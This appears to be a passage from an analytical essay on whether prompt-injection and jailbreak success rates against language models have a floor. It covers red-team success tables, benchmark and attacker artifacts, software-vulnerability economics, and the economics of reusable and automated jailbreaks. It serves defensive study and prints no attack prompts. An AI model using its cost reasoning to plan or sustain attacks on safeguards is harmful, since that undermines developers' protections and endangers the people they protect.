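| Mythos Preview | 0.0%, 0 of 40 | 0.43%, 3 of 14 | 5.9%, 19 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
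| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |

Opus 5 is far more robust than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, but newer models were not always more robust. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview in all three, and much worse in the browser. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts at every goal in an earlier coding test, but attacks later succeeded against Opus 4.8 in more than half the scenarios. This is probably partly because the later attacker was stronger, having trained against the newer Sonnet 4.6.

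Opus 5's results in the graphical interface come closest to what a floor might look like. The attacker succeeded in one of the 14 scenarios, with or without extended reasoning and with or without an extra detector for injected instructions. The 0.54% in the table is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. With the detector, the rate there was about 3.5%, so at least one of 200 attempts would still almost always succeed. This could be a weakness that more work on defences cannot remove, or one that Anthropic hasn't fixed yet. One scenario and one model aren't enough evidence to tell which.

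Extra safeguards changed the browser results more than the choice of model did. For Mythos 5, the safeguards in use in June cut the attack success rate from 29.7% to 6.5% of attempts. Anthropic then updated the safeguards in response to failures in the 129 test scenarios, and the rate fell to zero in all of them. That result is therefore weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Four things that change together

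Attacks, benchmarks, safeguards and models all change between product releases, and each change can make measured attack success rates level off or fall for reasons unrelated to a floor.

Developers replace benchmarks when models score too well for the results to be useful. Until June, Anthropic reported results on an older collection of prompt injections, where attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded within 100 attempts 4.8% of the time. The company then retired the collection because Claude models had scored close to the maximum for several releases. A single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.1% of the time on the old collection and 0.5% on the new one, a fivefold increase that came from the change of test, since the model was the same.

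Repeatedly replacing tests with harder ones can create the appearance of a floor. Suppose each release cuts the attack success rate on any given test to a third, and once the rate reaches 1%, the company switches to a harder test that starts at 9%. The published figures would cycle through 9%, 3% and 1% indefinitely and never fall below 1%, even though the rate on each test would have kept falling towards zero if the test had stayed in use.

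The attacker used in a test can bias the results in either direction. Anthropic trains its coding attacker against older models and then uses it on newer ones, which makes the newer models look more robust than they are because the attacker is better adapted to their predecessors. Conversely, if the attacker improves between one system card and the next, a new model can look no better than an old one that was tested against a weaker attacker. The UK institute reports the jailbreaks it finds to the companies, which then fix them, so a published jailbreak often applies to a version that no longer exists.

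Testers define success differently. The UK institute requires a universal jailbreak to draw out answers about as accurate as an unprotected model's, FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in a domain, and Anthropic requires the jailbreak to unlock most or all hacking tasks. The types of attack tested also differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% per attempt is for prompt injections, while the 1.4% that Gray Swan's tracker gave for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is for requests about chemical weapons, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI halved its rate.

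A fair series of tests across model versions would need a company to keep each old version running with its safeguards unchanged. Testers would then give a fresh attacker the same number of hours against each version, on the same tasks and with the same judge. Anthropic does part of this when it re-tests older models alongside a new one. Outsiders would struggle to do the rest, because they can't stop a company from updating the filters on a released model.

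## Software flaws as a model for living with a floor

Banks and hospitals run on software that nobody believes is free of flaws. Its makers fix what people find, and its operators watch for break-ins and try to limit the damage. If some attacks on language models will always get through, the same practices might be enough. That depends on whether fixes use up the supply of flaws and on how much an attack must cost before it stops being worthwhile. Security researchers were studying both questions long before anyone wrote a jailbreak.

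### Whether flaws run out

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. If a program has a fixed stock of vulnerabilities and every repair removes one, each new one should take longer to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) looked for this slowdown in a public NIST database by counting the flaws reported in each quarter after the release of four operating systems. Windows NT 4.0 had 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 had 106, and neither showed a visible decline in quarterly reports over nearly seven years. Any decline for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 was too weak to distinguish from chance.

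Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in the rate of discovery only for 1999. Pooling all 1,391 flaws showed a decline with a half-life of about 2.5 years, but a constant rate fitted about as well. Rescorla treated the 2.5-year half-life as the most favourable estimate the data could support, because a database covering a few years misses flaws that stay hidden for longer.

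This matters because publishing a flaw has a cost. Attackers learn about it, and many users are slow to install the fix. Let C₁ be the harm from attacks after publication, C₂ the extra harm if criminals find the flaw first and use it secretly, and r the chance that they would ever find it. Publishing reduces expected harm only if

r × (C₁ + C₂) > C₁.

If secret use adds 10% to the harm, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only if r is above 91%. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, r is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good. Rescorla therefore suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

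*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reached a more hopeful result with better data. Rescorla's database often left out old versions of a program, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw from the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They followed the flaws already present in the May 1998 version for 7.5 years. People reported 58 of them in the first half of that period and 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the sixth year. Even so, half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline, which the larger data set corrected.

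Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws. The rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, so this is a case of slow decay. If the same curve continued, OpenBSD's original code would still produce about 1.5 reports a year after 75 years, compared with about nine a year at the end of the study. A curve like this has no finite total number of reports, so the 67.6% is only a rough guide.

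Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for the Mozilla and Tomcat projects, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of flaws therefore depends partly on how many people were working. In terms of attacks on models, these studies measure successes at an unknown and changing budget b, which is weaker evidence about a limit than a test at a fixed b.

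New code also brings new flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. OpenBSD benefited from changing slowly, with 61% of its code unaltered after 7.5 years. Training a new language model replaces much more at once and may undo some earlier repairs. This may be one reason Anthropic's Mythos 5 resisted prompt injection less well than Mythos Preview.

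### Sparse or dense

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, credits the security writer Bruce Schneier with asking whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw is real progress if a program has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has 6,000. A developer who trains a model to resist one more jailbreak faces the same question about jailbreaks.

The best evidence on how often two people find the same flaw comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits from a private group's collection, dating from 2002 to 2016. Exploits are working methods of attacking a flaw, and these targeted zero-days, flaws that the public and the software's maker did not yet know about. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5. In a typical year, outsiders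 found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group held, compared with 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. The results could also mean either that flaws are so numerous that two hunters rarely find the same one, or that they are few but very hard to find. A rival who finds six flaws a year in a pool of 100 rediscovers any given flaw at the same rate as one who finds 60 in a pool of 1,000, but fixing a flaw helps far more in the smaller pool.

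Geer proposes borrowing a method from wildlife biology to estimate the size of the pool. A biologist catches and marks n₁ frogs, releases them, and later catches n₂, of which m are marked. The pond then holds about n₁n₂/m frogs. The same calculation could work for jailbreaks. If one team finds 20 different jailbreaks, another finds 15, and three are the same, the estimate is 100. If 12 are the same, it is 25. The method assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate will usually be too low. Testers would also have to agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak.

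Another version uses only the drop in flaws found from one search to the next. If each search removes the same share of the remaining flaws, the original number is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found in the first and second searches. Geer suggests applying this to the OpenBSD study, which had 58 reports in its first half and 28 in its second. This gives about 112 original flaws, of which people had found 77%. That is higher than the model's 67.6%, and it assumes people searched equally hard in both halves.

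Experts have disagreed about whether software flaws can be used up, partly because they were considering different sets of flaws. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for one buyer to corner the market, while Schneier thought them plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones would still help a great deal. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that intensive work can secure particular programs such as Chrome, but that there is so much code, changing so fast, that new flaws appear faster than they can be repaired. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that any modern deployed software always has more flaws to find.

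### Machines that find flaws, and proofs that exclude them

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* states that frontier models have found thousands of exploitable zero-days in the most audited code in the world, which the firm takes as confirmation that flaws are dense.

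When a model finds many flaws in code that people have audited for years, it shows that the audits missed a lot, but not that the supply of flaws is endless. A new search method will normally find more on its first search than on its tenth. Better evidence would come from having the same model search the same code repeatedly, fixing the flaws after each search, and counting how many it finds each time. The same test would work for jailbreaks.

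Automated search also makes it much riskier than it was in 2004 to leave a flaw alone on the assumption that nobody else will find it. If many people search with similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. With a rediscovery chance r of 5.7%, Rescorla's inequality favours publication only if secret use would do more than 16 times as much harm as the attacks that follow publication. At r = 50%, secret use would need to do only slightly more harm than those attacks.

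Defenders can use the same models to prove that some flaws are absent. Formal verification, which produces a proof that a computer can check, has usually taken experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries in their compiled form. They also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

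The libraries already had test programs that feed them many automatically generated inputs to see if they crash. Such tests can miss a crash if they never try the input that causes it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input under 64 megabytes, given a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Within those conditions, an attack that relies on such a crash has a success rate of exactly zero at any budget.

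A library can pass formal verification and still return a wrong answer, and an attacker might reach it through code that the proofs do not cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "verified".

The main obstacle to proving a language model secure is stating precisely what to prove, since a ban on helping anyone build a weapon is much vaguer than a ban on a program reading memory outside its own block. Rules about an agent's actions can be exact, which is why Garby and colleagues could prove a security guarantee for their agent language, while nobody has proved one for refusals.

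### What an attack has to earn

Many attackers give up when an attack costs more than it brings in. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p its chance of success and G the gain from a success. An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the attack pays when

G > c/p.

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a success costs $100 on average, so the attack is profitable only if the attacker expects to gain more than $100 from a success. A defender can make attacks unprofitable by lowering the success rate p, raising the cost per attempt c, or lowering the gain G from a success. If p has a floor, training and filtering can raise the average cost of a success only up to c divided by that floor, and any further protection has to come from raising c or lowering G.

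A reusable jailbreak changes the calculation, because the attacker pays once to find it and then uses it many times. At $100 an hour, the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak cost about $17 to find, and the seven-hour one for a later system about $700. The cost per use then falls with the number of uses:

| Number of uses | 10-minute jailbreak | Seven-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 | $700 |
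| 100 | $0.17 | $7 |
| 10,000 | under 1 cent | $0.07 |

The later defence costs the attacker 42 times as much in every row, which would deter someone with a single question but would hardly deter someone who sells access to thousands of customers.

Rapid patching raises an attacker's cost per use by limiting how many times an attack can be used. Suppose the seven-hour jailbreak serves 100 customers a day. If the developer blocks it after one day, each use has cost $7, and if it lasts a month, about 23 cents. Military planners face the same problem when they maintain cyber weapons. RAND estimated that keeping at least five working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per working weapon per year, partly because updates keep closing the flaws they use.

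Account bans raise c. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a success costs $10. If the provider closes an account after five suspicious attempts and a new account costs $20, each attempt costs another $4 and a success costs about $4,010, though the model is no more robust. Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get and the provider recognises the attempts. Monitoring makes it possible to recognise them and also helps the provider find new jailbreaks early.

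Limits on what a system can do reduce G. A thief gains less from an agent that needs a person to approve each payment it drafts than from one that can pay on its own. These limits also make more work for the user, who has to approve the honest payments too.

### Prices and bounties as measures of strength

The cost of breaking a system is easier to interpret than a success rate because it accounts for the number of attempts. Ozment and Schechter describe Schechter's proposal to measure this cost with a market for undiscovered flaws. The price of a flaw would approximate the labour needed to find one, so buyers could compare the security of two products by the prices of their flaws.

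Actual prices are less informative. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote the finding that an exploit's cost comes mostly from its value and scarcity, and less from labour. According to extracts from the RAND report in blkstone's (2017) *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, the buyer often sets the price regardless of how long the work took. One firm charged three to five times the prices published by Zerodium, a company that buys exploits. A high price can therefore mean that a product is hard to break or that many people want to break it. A jailbreak for a rare kind of misuse could be very hard to find and still sell for little.

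A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report a flaw, is more informative when nobody claims it. A hunter whose time is worth $100 an hour has reason to search for a $25,000 prize if they expect to find a flaw in less than 250 hours. An unclaimed prize is evidence that finding one takes longer than that, but only if skilled hunters have tried.

Participants found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public bounty before the launch of Fable 5, which implies that finding one would take more than about 330 hours on average, or $33,000 at $100 an hour. FAR.AI's estimate for Fable 5, over $14,000, is of the same order of magnitude, although the two tests used different methods and requests. Both figures are lower limits for particular attackers, and a new idea could make the next jailbreak much cheaper.

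A hunter also has a financial reason to sell a jailbreak to other buyers, such as criminals, if they would pay more than the bounty. Many hunters would still refuse for other reasons.

### How much defence to buy

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out in 2002 how much a company should spend on preventing a loss. Suppose the loss is L, its probability without extra protection is v, and spending z dollars reduces the probability to v × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the money works. The company wants to minimise

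v × L × e^(−kz) + z,

the expected loss plus the spending. The best choice is z = ln(kvL)/k, as long as kvL is above 1. If it is below 1, the protection isn't worth buying at all. As a share of the expected loss vL, the best choice is ln(y)/y, where y = kvL. This share is largest when y = e, about 2.718, and equals 1/e there, or about 37%. So the company should never spend more than 37% of the expected loss.

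A company with a 20% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $2 million, which justifies spending at most about $736,000 on protection. Where spending that much is justified, it cuts the probability of the loss from 20% to 7.4%. If protection works ten times as well per dollar, the company should spend only about $243,000, which cuts the probability to 0.74%, because any further spending would cost more than it saves.

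Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for two families of curves, and it fails for some others. For example, if spending $1.5 million removes the whole risk and spending any less does nothing, the company should spend all of it. Defences against jailbreaks could have similar thresholds, for example if a filter is useless until it covers every language the model can use.

Suppose 5 of the 20 percentage points are a floor, a risk that no spending on prevention can remove. The rule then applies only to the other 15 points, so the most the company should spend on prevention falls to about $552,000. The floor leaves an expected loss of $500,000. Halving the possible loss, by giving the system fewer powers or keeping better backups, would remove $250,000 of that. A company facing a floor can therefore do better by limiting the damage than by buying more prevention.

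These calculations require estimates of v and L. Because v depends on how many attackers try and how successful they are, a benchmark success rate is only part of what is needed to estimate v.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the software flaw it most resembles. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs it. The flaw dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. They are now rare because developers adopted parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database treats whatever the attacker types as data.

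A language model has no such separation, and David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but for a language model David C advises them to design as if an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. Buyers should be wary of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

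Language-model agents have a partial equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. CaMeL, a design that David C recommends, does for an agent's plan much of what parameterised queries do for a database command, because untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan. An equivalent is missing mainly where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document.

A known fix also takes time to spread. David C says SQL improved because a decade of break-ins and data leaks led to better defaults, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to existing products.

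Vassilev's advice to keep updating guardrails applies the software model to jailbreaks, because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. But Vassilev also describes the ways of hiding harmful intent as effectively limitless, and if they are all equally easy to find, each update removes a negligible share of them. The advice makes most sense if attackers mainly reuse published prompts. Franco's results support it in that case, since fixed disguises now rarely work on Anthropic's models, although adaptive search still does.

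### Where the comparison breaks down

A software patch removes a flaw from every copy that installs it, whereas training a model on a jailbreak makes similar prompts less likely to work, by an amount nobody can predict. If an attacker needs seven hours to find a new variant after each weekly patch, that costs about $36,400 a year at $100 an hour, and a criminal who earns more than that will keep paying. If each fix removes a more general weakness, the cost keeps rising. The increase in attack time from 10 minutes to seven hours suggests that defenders fixed more than individual prompts, although this evidence comes from two systems.

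Software has had a milder form of this problem. Ablon's data show that protections introduced around 2007 led exploit developers to switch from one type of memory overflow to another.

The model fits hosted systems best. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. A company that runs its language model on its own servers can do that for every user at once. The harm from publication, C₁, then nearly disappears, and fixing a jailbreak is worthwhile even if nobody else would have found it for years.

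An open-weight model has none of these advantages. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't patch their copies, ban their accounts or see what they ask. Slow updates are already a problem for ordinary software. RAND found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Owners of those systems usually want the update, but someone misusing a model will keep the most vulnerable version. A jailbreak keeps working on that version, so the effort of finding it, spread over unlimited uses, tends to zero per use. Developers have to build in protection before release, for example by filtering the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did.

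Automated attackers also weaken the economic argument. On a cryptography mailing list in 2004, Birger Toedtmann objected that Rescorla's paper left out the damage from automated, large-scale attacks and assumed small groups working by hand. The same objection applies to pricing a jailbreak in hours of expert time. If software can make an attempt for 10 cents, p has to be as low as one in 7,000 for a success to cost $700. If attempts become ten times cheaper, p has to fall to one in 70,000 to keep that price. With a floor at one in 1,000, the price of a success keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, from $100 to $10 and then to $1. The defender would have to impose costs that do not fall with the price of computing, such as requiring a new verified account.

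Automation also helps the defender, who can run the same automated attacks before release and fix the weaknesses they find. The defender has to fix enough of them to make attacks difficult, while an attacker needs only one, so the two sides don't benefit equally from the same tools. Automation probably helps the defender more when jailbreaks are sparse.

Some harms do not fit Gordon and Loeb's rule. An attacker who wants to cause a disaster isn't looking for a profit, so raising the cost of an attack deters them only if it exceeds their budget. The rule also counts only the company's own losses. Suppose a jailbreak has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost society $1 trillion and the company all $100 million it owns. The company's losses justify spending at most about $37,000, while society's would justify up to about $368 million. A company following the rule would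 therefore spend far too little unless liability law or regulation made it count society's losses.

Averages are also less useful for judging such harms. A bank that loses a little to fraud every day can offset those losses with its income and learn from each one. A single release of a dangerous pathogen can't be offset, and nobody has reliable figures for how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Developers can instead set the highest probability they would accept and test whether their defences meet it. If there is a floor above that level, they would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or restrict who can use it.
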